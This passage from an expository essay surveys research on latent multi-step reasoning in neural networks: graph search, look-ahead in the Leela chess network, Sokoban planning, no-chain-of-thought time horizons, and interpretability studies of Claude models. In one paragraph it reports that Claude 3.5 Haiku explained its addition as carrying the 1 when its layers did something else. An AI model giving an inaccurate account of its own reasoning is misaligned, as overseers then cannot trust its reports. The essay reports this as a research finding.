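Saparov and colleagues also tried having the network write out its steps. In one version, the network continues a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size they tested, but learning got harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples, though more computation overall. In the other version, the network first picks a visited vertex with an unexplored neighbour and then outputs that neighbour. This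 was also harder to learn on larger graphs, and using larger networks didn't help.

The paper concludes that chain of thought doesn't solve the problem, but this is too strong for the first version, which the networks did learn. On a ring, the next step is always a single lookup, whereas backing up from a dead end in graph search requires the network to compare the list of visited vertices with the list of edges, so a written step can itself be a hard problem.

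### Algorithmic capture

A network that solves graphs of 41 vertices may have learned a general procedure or something that works only at that size. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, propose a test based on how much retraining larger problems need. Choose an acceptable failure rate δ and train the network on P₀ examples of size up to T₀. The network has captured the task if, for every larger size T, it gets back below that failure rate after at most

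C₀ log(T/T₀)

additional examples, where C₀ may depend on δ but not on T. If doubling the size takes 1,000 more examples, a problem 1,024 times as large may take only 10,000.

They allow some retraining because attention spreads more thinly over longer inputs, so even a correct procedure may need adjusting. If the number of examples could grow in proportion to T, the network could learn the task again at each size.

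By this test, transformers captured three tasks: induction (finding an earlier occurrence of a token and copying what followed it), sorting, and finding a three-token string in a longer one. The evidence for string matching holds on average, but individual runs varied. Transformers didn't capture shortest paths or minimum cuts (a minimum cut is the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal separates two vertices). For both, the number of extra examples needed grew faster and faster with size, even in networks of 40 layers. Transformers also didn't capture parsing sentences from a formal grammar. The definition covers all sizes, but the experiments covered at most a few-hundredfold range, so these results are evidence for or against capture and can't prove either.

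Davidovich and Ringel also prove a limit for infinitely wide transformers, which can express any function. In this limit the trained network's output has a simple form,

f(X) = Σ αᵢ K(X, Xᵢ)

where the Xᵢ are the training examples, the αᵢ are fixed weights and K measures the similarity of two inputs. Random sampling can estimate each K in about T³ operations. Capture keeps the number of examples down to a logarithm of T, so the whole sum takes about T³ operations, apart from logarithmic factors. Anything such a network captures must therefore have an algorithm that is usually right and about that fast. A task that needs more work than this is out of reach.

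The bound adds little for real models. A forward pass through a transformer of fixed size takes only about T² operations, so we already know it can't do a computation that needs T⁴. Davidovich and Ringel lower their bound to about T² by assuming that finite networks approach the infinite limit quickly enough. Their supporting proof covers one kind of training and bounds the gap between finite and infinite networks by P⁵/N, where P is the number of examples and N is the width. With 1,000 examples, the width would have to be well above 10¹⁵ for the proof to guarantee a small gap.

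More importantly for graph search, the bound counts total operations but not how many must happen in sequence. Shortest paths and minimum cuts both fall within the bound, as Davidovich and Ringel acknowledge, so it doesn't explain why transformers failed to capture them.

### When the graph is in the weights

So far, each example has had its own graph, given in the prompt. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, instead trained networks to memorize one large graph. The graph is a star, with many separate paths of equal length leading out from a central vertex. Given the last vertex of a path, the network has to write out the path from the centre.

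Bachmann and Nagarajan designed this star-graph task in 2024 to defeat next-token training. Once the first vertex is known, each later one is the next along the path. The first vertex is hard to predict because the network has to trace the whole path back from its end. When the star was in the prompt, networks learned the easy steps and guessed the first vertex, even on tiny graphs. A network that Saparov and colleagues trained on balanced data solved stars in the prompt almost perfectly, so the failure isn't a limit of the architecture.

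The composition argument suggests that the task should be even harder when the star is stored in the weights. The network must chain up to ten stored facts, and because it learns only from the final result, the search should grow exponentially with the number of hops. To avoid making the task easier, Noroozizadeh and colleagues gave all the paths the same length, so the network could not start with short ones. They trained it on every edge and on the first vertex of 75% of the paths, with no supervision for the vertices in between, and tested it on the remaining paths.

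On star graphs with up to 50,000 vertices, transformers still correctly predicted the first vertex of unseen paths far more often than chance, and in some cases every time. Mamba, a state-space model, also succeeded.

The explanation they propose is that the network doesn't chain the facts. It could store each edge as a separate entry in a table, with unrelated vectors for the vertices:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

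where Φ(u) is the vector for vertex u and the matrix W holds the table. Finding the start of a path would then take one lookup per edge. Or it could arrange the vectors themselves so that nearby vertices have similar ones:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v)

If all the vertices on a path have similar vectors, the network only has to pick the neighbour of the centre that best matches the vertex at the end, which takes one comparison instead of ten hops.

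The learned vectors fit this account. The first and last vertices of a path had more similar vectors than vertices from different paths, even though they never appeared together in the edge training. The pattern also emerged when the network trained only on edges, and the network then needed only a little further training on first vertices to solve unseen paths. The networks failed when the researchers froze the vectors at their random starting values. This failure is better evidence that the arrangement matters than the similarity alone.

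### Why the geometry forms

It is less clear why gradient descent arranges the vectors this way when a table would fit the edges equally well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues rule out several natural explanations:

- Training on paths isn't necessary, because edges alone produce the pattern.
- The networks have room for a table, and small ones can learn it when their vectors are frozen.
- The table isn't harder to find. On a tiny star it formed in two training steps, while the geometry took about a hundred.
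- The geometry isn't much more compact. For sparse graphs such as stars, the table is at most about twice as complex.

They have a partial answer from a much simpler network, with one layer of vectors and nothing in between. Write the graph as a matrix A, with a 1 for each pair of vertices that share an edge. The matrix Aˡ then counts the routes of l steps between each pair. Any such matrix is a sum of patterns, A = Σ λᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ, and taking the power only changes the strengths:

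Aˡ = Σ λᵢˡ eᵢeᵢᵀ

A pattern twice as strong as another at one step is 1,024 times as strong at ten steps. The strongest patterns in the list of edges therefore also describe which vertices are close over long distances. In the simple network, training keeps roughly these patterns and filters out the rest, even though the network has more than enough room for all of them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues give a partial proof of how this happens.

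This doesn't explain why a transformer favours the geometry over an ordinary table, because the simple network can't store such a table. A transformer's vectors are also less orderly than the simple network's, and the researchers conjecture that it mixes the two kinds of storage. Some networks place neighbours far apart and vertices two steps apart close together, apparently because this keeps them from predicting the input vertex as its own neighbour. Adding an edge from each vertex to itself usually removes this pattern, which may be why the b-to-b examples of Lin, Chen and Xu helped networks chain two facts.

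The result weakens the argument that many hops require many layers or exponentially more data, because that argument assumes the network stores its facts separately. Gradient descent can chain the facts over many updates during training and leave the result where a single pass can read it. This works only if the graph stays the same, which rules out a new puzzle in the prompt, and only if closeness in the graph can answer the question. The questions of Yao and colleagues combined 20 different relations between random people, and knowing that two people are close in such a network does little to identify the teacher of someone's instructor. Noroozizadeh and colleagues report success on some graphs harder than stars, but all their evidence comes from artificial tasks of this kind, and results for chained facts in ordinary language remain mixed.

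## Chess: look-ahead that gradient descent found unaided

A chess position is usually new to the network, unlike a memorized graph, and the best move often depends on the moves that follow. For example, a knight move may be best because a pawn has to take the knight, which lets the rook give mate. A network that answers in one pass must either work through such a line inside its layers or judge the move by how the board looks.

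*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine similar to AlphaZero, learned to look ahead. The full engine uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations guided by the network. The researchers removed the search and studied only the policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a position.

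This network provides an unusually clean test. It plays well despite having only one forward pass per position and no way to write out intermediate steps. A bot running on a slightly smaller version reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess. Each of the 64 squares is a token, so researchers know where to look for information about a move. Information can pass between any two squares in either direction, unlike between tokens in a language model, but it still moves only upwards through 15 layers. Look-ahead is also clearly defined, since the network has to represent a later move and that representation has to affect its choice of the first one.

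### Positions that need look-ahead

In this research a "move" is one turn by one player. The first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next turn. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A much smaller network (390,000 parameters, compared with 109 million) gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the best line.
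- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black can only take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4.

Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and these puzzles can't show how often it does in ordinary games. The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. Such lines have few branches, so they are much easier to follow than most chess.

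### Patching the squares of future moves

If Leela computes that the rook will reach h4, the column for h4 may contain some trace of this, even though the move Leela has to choose is a knight move to g6. The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a slightly different position by adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece. They chose changes that cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% but barely affected the small network. They then patched vectors from the changed position into a run on the original one, one square and one layer at a time.

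They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. At layer 10, replacing the vector at the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the third move's target, the first move's target and the square they had changed. That effect averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

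The most important square also changes with depth. In the early layers it is the square that differs between the two positions, in the middle layers it is the third move's target, and in the last layers it is the first move's target, where the network reads off its answer. One would expect this order if Leela used the third move to choose the first. The second move's target had no comparable effect, perhaps because the reply was obvious.

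### From the later move to the first

Jenner and colleagues found that one attention head, number 12 in layer 12, often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's, as from h4 to g6. In 29.8% of puzzles, the connection that does this was the strongest of the head's 4,096. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. That is a large effect for one of about 1.5 million attention weights, and removing the head's other 4,095 connections together typically did much less. But in most puzzles, zeroing the one connection lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so this head can't be the only route.

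Another 78 of the 360 heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. A rook head, for instance, mostly connects squares that a rook could travel between. In a puzzle where the third move puts a rook on h4, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except through the connection for the third move itself. In 60% of puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, interventions of this kind lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Doing the same to heads for other pieces, or to a random square, had little effect. This is probably the best evidence for look-ahead, because it suggests that Leela computes what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

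Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target. It gives every square y a score

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t₁))

where h(y) is the vector at square y, t₁ is the first move's target, and U and V are learned matrices. After layer 12, the highest-scoring square was the right one in 92% of the test puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe isn't working out the answer by itself. The patching and blocking experiments show that Leela also uses information from this square.

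### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's target square mattered in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh's had a small effect, and a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz therefore puts the limit of Leela's look-ahead at about seven moves, four by the player and three replies. The limit may come from the number of layers or from training on positions where a seventh move rarely matters, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

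For some puzzles, head 12 carried information from the fifth move's target square to the first move's without passing through the third's. At this stage, then, Leela doesn't need a separate layer for each move in the line. How it finds the fifth move is less clear.

The mechanism also varies with the position. Head 12 matters most after a sacrifice, when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the player's next move lands elsewhere. If all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Jenner and colleagues had already seen weaker results when the first two moves landed on different squares. In those puzzles, removing head 12's other 4,095 connections did more damage than removing the special one. Cruz found that head 12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in longer lines without checkmate.

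A search has to compare different lines of play, but the original experiments followed only one. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves that led to separate lines. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other, as one would expect if Leela compares where the two lines lead. However, the published groups contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each, and comparing two lines is much simpler than searching a tree with dozens of choices at every turn. Cruz leaves open whether Leela is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

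I would describe the network as looking ahead along a few short, mostly forced lines. The direct link from the fifth move to the first could also fit a pattern matcher that had learned that a certain sacrifice often comes before a certain mate. But a pattern matcher would need a great many patterns that also depend on where a particular piece could go next.

### Right answers that the last layers discard

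Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, confirmed the main results but found an important qualification. They adapted the logit lens to Leela to read off a preferred move after every layer (numbered from 0), and had the resulting players compete in a tournament.

| Move read off after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
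| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

More than half of the total rating gain comes after layer 10, around where information about the third move reaches the first move's square. But the ratings for early layers may be too low, because the output step is fitted to vectors in the form the last layer produces.

Using nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues, they found 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves and 8,648 that it "forgets", meaning that an intermediate layer ranks the right move highest but the full network outputs another. Look-ahead still works in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square has an unusually large effect, and the probe is right up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. But the last layers usually replace a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one.

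Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change corrected 519 wrong answers and introduced 129 new ones. A network can therefore compute the right answer through several dependent steps and still give the wrong one, so wrong answers alone are weak evidence of a missing information flow.

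### What the search taught the network

Leela's training data came from explicit tree search. Earlier networks played games against themselves, and before each move the search explored many continuations. The policy network learned from the results by minimizing

L = −Σ π(m) log p(m)

where π(m) is the share of the search's visits that went to move m and p(m) is the probability the network gives it. This is a much richer signal than a reward for winning, because it grades the alternatives in every position. In the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues found that this target would put 93.1% of its weight on the right move, so the objective isn't what makes Leela discard it.

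The search still provides a training target only for the next move. The target for the knight move to g6 doesn't include the rook on h4, so this isn't intermediate supervision of the kind that helped with parity and multiplication. But self-play provides something close to a curriculum. A game that ends in mate passes through positions one move from the end, where the network can learn to recognize the mate, and positions three moves from the end, where it can build on that. This probably helped as small rings did in the cycle task, although none of the chess experiments tests it.

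Leela's designers also helped by listing, in the input for each square, the other squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, so the network didn't have to discover the geometry of the board. Gradient descent found the look-ahead without anyone specifying it, but it had excellent data and a convenient layout. Leela seems to have learned a short procedure for working out consequences, whereas Lunt describes a trained network as a store of patterns.

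### Planning in Sokoban without a search to copy

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network trained without tree search on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by reinforcement learning and had no built-in planner or model of the game. It has three recurrent layers, which run three times per move, and the top layer's output feeds back into the bottom one. Probes could predict from the network's activations, for each square, where the player would step and which way a box would go. The researchers then changed the third layer's activations by adding the probe's vectors for a longer route. The player took that route in 98.8% of test levels, compared with 27.8% when they added random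 vectors. For a box's route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the network's method in its weights. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, a few squares at a time. If a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases it. When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other training runs. The network does choose between paths, but the shorter one tends to win because it connects first. An earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found no sign that the network assigns a value to each complete plan and picks the best, though the researchers had low confidence in that negative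 result.

The earlier paper also shows the network using extra serial depth. The player sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, and its plan improves faster than usual while it does. Making it wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. But on simple zig-zag levels, the network solved sizes up to 15 × 15 and failed on larger ones, however long it waited. In the later work, multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level, apparently because long paths no longer faded before they were complete.

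## How much frontier language models work out without writing steps

Leela has to find a good move in a single pass and is trained to do so. Language models mostly learn to handle hard problems by writing a long chain of thought, so how much they can work out without one has to be measured.

Gould, Ward and colleagues measured it in *Think Fast* (June 2026). They gave language models more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks and had them answer without any chain of thought. The main result is a 50% time horizon, a measure popularized by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in the time a person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. The usual way to find it is to fit a curve such as

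p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of a right answer, t the time a person would take, h the horizon, and b how steeply success falls off. With h at three minutes and b at 1, the model would get 80% of 45-second questions right and 20% of 12-minute ones. A three-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person does in three minutes.

A second measure, the reasoning-token horizon, uses the amount of written reasoning a question would normally take instead of the time a person would need. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of just over three minutes and a reasoning-token horizon of just over 1,500 tokens.

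The time horizon has doubled roughly once a year for six years, a 64-fold increase, which implies that it started at about three seconds. If the trend continues, the horizon will grow from three minutes in 2026 to 12 minutes in 2028 and 48 minutes in 2030. But it would reach about two hours in 2030 if it doubled every nine months, and only 28 minutes if it doubled every 15 months.

### The gap to models that write

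Time horizons have grown much faster when models can write steps and use tools. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, but METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months.

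Doubling every four months is an eightfold increase in a year. If horizons without written steps only double each year, the ratio between the two quadruples annually.

The levels aren't directly comparable, because METR's tasks are mostly software work and *Think Fast* uses benchmark questions. GPT-5.5 without writing and GPT-4 with writing both come out at about three minutes, but this doesn't show that they are equally capable. The growth rates are a fairer comparison, but they don't fully separate the effect of writing steps from the effect of better forward passes. An agent that works for hours runs many forward passes, and it makes fewer mistakes if each pass is better.

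### What three minutes measures

Models may have seen some benchmark questions and answers in training, since these circulate on the internet. Recalling an answer takes one lookup, however long a person would need to work it out. Memorization could inflate the trend as well as the scores, because older benchmarks have had more time to spread into newer models' training data. Testing models on new questions, or on old ones with the numbers changed, would be a good check.

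Even without memorization, the horizon is weak evidence of serial depth, because a network can combine steps in pairs, as with the cups, while a person takes them one at a time. The token horizon is also weak evidence, because much of the written reasoning it counts must be restatement, checking, or work that can be done in parallel. Writing 1,500 tokens takes 1,500 forward passes through every layer, and a single pass couldn't replace them if every token were a reasoning step that depended on the one before. Both horizons measure how much work a single pass can replace, and wider networks with more stored knowledge can raise them without computing a longer chain.

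The human times are another weak point. Timing people on 30,000 questions would be a huge undertaking, and estimated times can be wrong. If every estimate is twice the true time, the horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is right. If estimates are off by a larger factor on questions that take longer, the doubling time is wrong too. For example, if the estimate goes up twentyfold whenever the true time goes up tenfold, an apparent doubling every year is really a doubling every 1.3 years. The token horizon doesn't use human times, but it depends on how wordy the model that writes the reasoning is.

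Pooling many benchmarks can also mix the effect of length with the effect of subject, if the short questions are mostly about facts and the long ones mostly about mathematics. A better test for serial limits would sort questions by the shortest chain of dependent steps that can solve them, as Yao and colleagues did with their questions about invented people.

### Two hops, a sum and a rhyme

Scores can't show whether a model chains intermediate results, so some researchers have looked inside the models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more interpretable substitute for its feed-forward blocks. The substitute is made of 30 million features, each of which tends to become active for one recognizable thing, such as Texas or a number ending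 in 6. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how features affected one another and the answer. The substitute doesn't match Haiku exactly, so the graph is a hypothesis, which they tested by changing the features in Haiku itself.

When Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged, while suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same question about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut, so Haiku uses both the two-step route and the kind of direct link that Liu and colleagues suspect in other models.

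Haiku adds two numbers by combining an estimate of the sum with its exact last digit. For 36 + 59, one group of features works with approximate sizes and estimates a sum near 92. Another uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to look up that the answer ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Unlike the method taught in school, this doesn't require carrying from column to column, so it takes few sequential steps. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, which is how people explain addition but bears little relation to what its layers do.

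The same lookup features are also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, Haiku had to predict the year, 1995, in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" were active there because the year of publication is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing them with the features for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Haiku therefore doesn't relearn this sum for every context.

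In the rhyming example, Haiku had to continue a couplet after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. When the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, Haiku ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

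In the carrot poem, changing the features at any token other than the line break had no effect. The plan is in the cached results for the line break, where later columns read it. Haiku therefore kept an unwritten plan through half a dozen tokens and used it to choose them, which doesn't fit Lunt's view that memory is lost after every token.

Lindsey and colleagues selected these examples because their method worked on them. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in only about half the poems. The experiments show that Haiku sometimes does these things, but not that it does them routinely.

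### A shared format for intermediate results

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked a more general question about newer Claude models: do intermediate results have a common form that many parts of the network can read? Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activation at layer n affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones:

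J(n) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(n, t)

Here h is the residual stream, t is the token where the change happens, t′ is the same token or a later one, and the average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J(n) and applying the model's output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce at some point. The logit lens skips the multiplication by J(n), so it misses much of what earlier layers hold.

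This gives each word in the vocabulary a direction, and usually only about 25 are active at once. Together they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activations the J-space, and most of their experiments test whether the model's silent reasoning depends on it.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the network's middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the answer that fit the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

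Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that the model represented the animal before the number. The researchers compared the two swaps to rule out the possibility that the spider direction contains some "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer without a second lookup.

The researchers also built a separate representation of each intermediate concept, without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part was much smaller, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. Most of the outside part's effect was indirect, since the figure dropped to 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

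In longer chains, the intermediate results appear in order. For example, Opus 4.5 can answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in one pass. At the last token, 21 ranked first about 71% of the way up the network, 42 about 8% further up, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching confirmed that those depths matter for the answer. The order is clearer than Liu and colleagues found in Llama 3, where the answer to a long chain of facts often became readable first. This may be because the sum, unlike a capital city, can't be recalled by loose association.

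A model can even work through unwritten steps while writing about something else. When asked to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting, Sonnet 4.5 copied the sentence correctly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in higher layers, "seven".

### How widely the results are available

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether different parts of the network read the same format by making the same swap in several contexts. Replacing France with China changed the answers to questions about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Across 16 such operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words, so the common format doesn't cover everything.

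The weights also provide evidence. Feed-forward blocks in the middle of the network amplify the lens's directions about ten times as much as random directions, and a small set of attention heads copies the lens's directions from token to token. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of these heads, 67% of the 25 leading words remained in the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off randomly chosen heads.

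This differs from the 8-layer network of Zhang and colleagues, which represented an entity in unrelated ways as an answer and as an input. With a shared format, many later operations can use "France" no matter what produced it.

Even with this format, only higher layers can use a result. Gurnee and colleagues borrow the term "global workspace" from a theory of the brain in which a shared store makes its contents available to many specialized processes through recurrent connections. A transformer has no such loops within a pass, and the lens finds meaningful content only between about 38% and 92% of the way up the layers. In Opus 4.5, 21 first appears at 71%, which doesn't leave room for many more steps of that size. One sum, examined at only 25 evenly spaced layers, is too little evidence for an exact limit.

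Suppressing the ten most active J-space directions at every token, over a wide band of layers, cut accuracy on the two-hop prompts to nearly zero. It hardly changed scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU or on sentiment classification. The benchmarks in *Think Fast* are varied, so they probably include both questions that need chained intermediate results and questions that don't, and the average score can improve without models chaining more steps.

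Writing out steps reduces this dependence. On grade-school mathematics, the same suppression reduced Sonnet 4.5's performance far less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Models can also do only limited work without writing. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time, and models had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic while keeping track of another idea.

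The lens gives directions only to concepts with one-token names, and some of its readouts can't be interpreted. Some swaps may have failed because of these limitations rather than because of the model. Blank readouts in the first third of the network may also mean that the lens can't read those layers, so results could be available earlier than it suggests.

### Do deeper models take more steps?

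Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) argue in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that larger models don't use their extra layers for longer chains of steps. If they did, the no-chain-of-thought horizon should keep rising with depth. Most of their experiments use Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much every later layer's output changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network still affected the token the model was about to produce, but it barely changed the outputs of the layers after it and had almost no effect on later tokens.

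Logit lens results are consistent with this, since the top candidates for the next token start to match the final ones about halfway through the network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half integrates information and the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities.

They then checked whether harder problems use deeper layers, with a depth score that averages the layer numbers, weighted by importance:

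d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l. The score didn't rise with the number of hops in a question or with the difficulty of a mathematics problem, based on 20 examples at each level. In another experiment, they trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has 48 layers, from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one with 28. Layers at the same relative height matched best, as they would if the deeper network did the same work in smaller increments.

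Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar methods across the Qwen 2.5 family. One of their measures finds the layer at which the network mostly stops erasing what is in the residual stream and starts strengthening it. They call this the effective depth, and they compared it on everyday reasoning (HellaSwag), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (AIME 2024):

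| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 16 | 11 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 | 46 | 46 |

By this measure, the models were about as deep on harder problems as on easier ones, and the versions that DeepSeek had trained on long chains of thought were no deeper. Hu and colleagues infer that such models reason better because they write more, and that each pass does much the same computation as it did before that training.

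They stress that effective depth stays at a roughly constant share of total depth, which means it grows as layers are added. The largest model has nearly three times as many effective layers as the smallest, which leaves room for longer chains even if most of the extra layers make smaller increments. They also admit that the measures are shaky. A different measure put the effective depth of the smallest reasoning model at 20 on HellaSwag, 24 on AIME and 1 on GSM8K.

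The flat depth score also has a more specific weakness, which is that it counts only effects on later tokens. In a two-hop question, the model may do the second lookup at the last token of the prompt and immediately output the result as the answer. Skipping the layers that did this lookup would ruin the answer but barely change the score. Csordás and colleagues also tested individual examples by erasing a token's activation at each layer to see when it stops mattering. In arithmetic, the later parts of a sum were no more important in deep layers than the earlier parts. They found the results for two-hop questions less clear.

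*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (April 2026) avoids the problem with later tokens by asking for one-token answers to questions about chains of relationships. As the chains got longer, models used more layers to combine information from different tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) also found that the use of depth varies, but in simpler ways. Early layers tend to predict common words, which later layers replace, and when the answer to a factual question runs to several tokens, the first token needs more depth than the rest.

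Opus 4.5's computation of the sum contradicts the strongest version of the claim by Csordás and colleagues. The model produced 21, 42 and 49 one after another in the top third of its layers, which on their account should only adjust probabilities. Opus is a newer model than theirs and was studied with a different method, so both findings may be right about the networks they cover.

They may also be right about different tokens. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that most layers in language models don't build new abstractions from the results of earlier layers. That is plausible for ordinary text, where few tokens depend on a long calculation, but an average over such text can easily miss those few.

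How much a model can work out without writing steps seems to depend largely on its training. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was stronger when the models didn't also have to predict the wording of the questions, which is mostly unpredictable. Fine-tuning a Llama model on similar problems mostly failed to produce this effect. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reports that fine-tuned models adapted their depth most when fine-tuning was less constrained, but they also lost some general language ability. Layers can evidently carry out longer chains of steps than pretrained models usually use them for. Training on text prediction rewards small improvements in probability at every token and gives a network few occasions to learn a long calculation without writing steps.

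## Looped transformers: more depth from the same layers

A looped transformer gets more depth by running the same block of layers several times in one forward pass. *Looped World Models* (2026) traces the idea to the Universal Transformer, which Dehghani and colleagues published in 2019. A typical design might have eight distinct layers:

1. The first two layers (the prelude) turn the tokens into vectors.
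2. The next four layers (the shared block) process those vectors.
3. The block's output goes back into its own first layer and the block runs again, four times in all.
4. The last two layers (the coda) turn the result into a prediction.

The network therefore does 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20 layers of sequential work with the weights of eight. Leaving out a normalization step, the vector after loop t is

s(t) = R(W[s(0); s(t − 1)])

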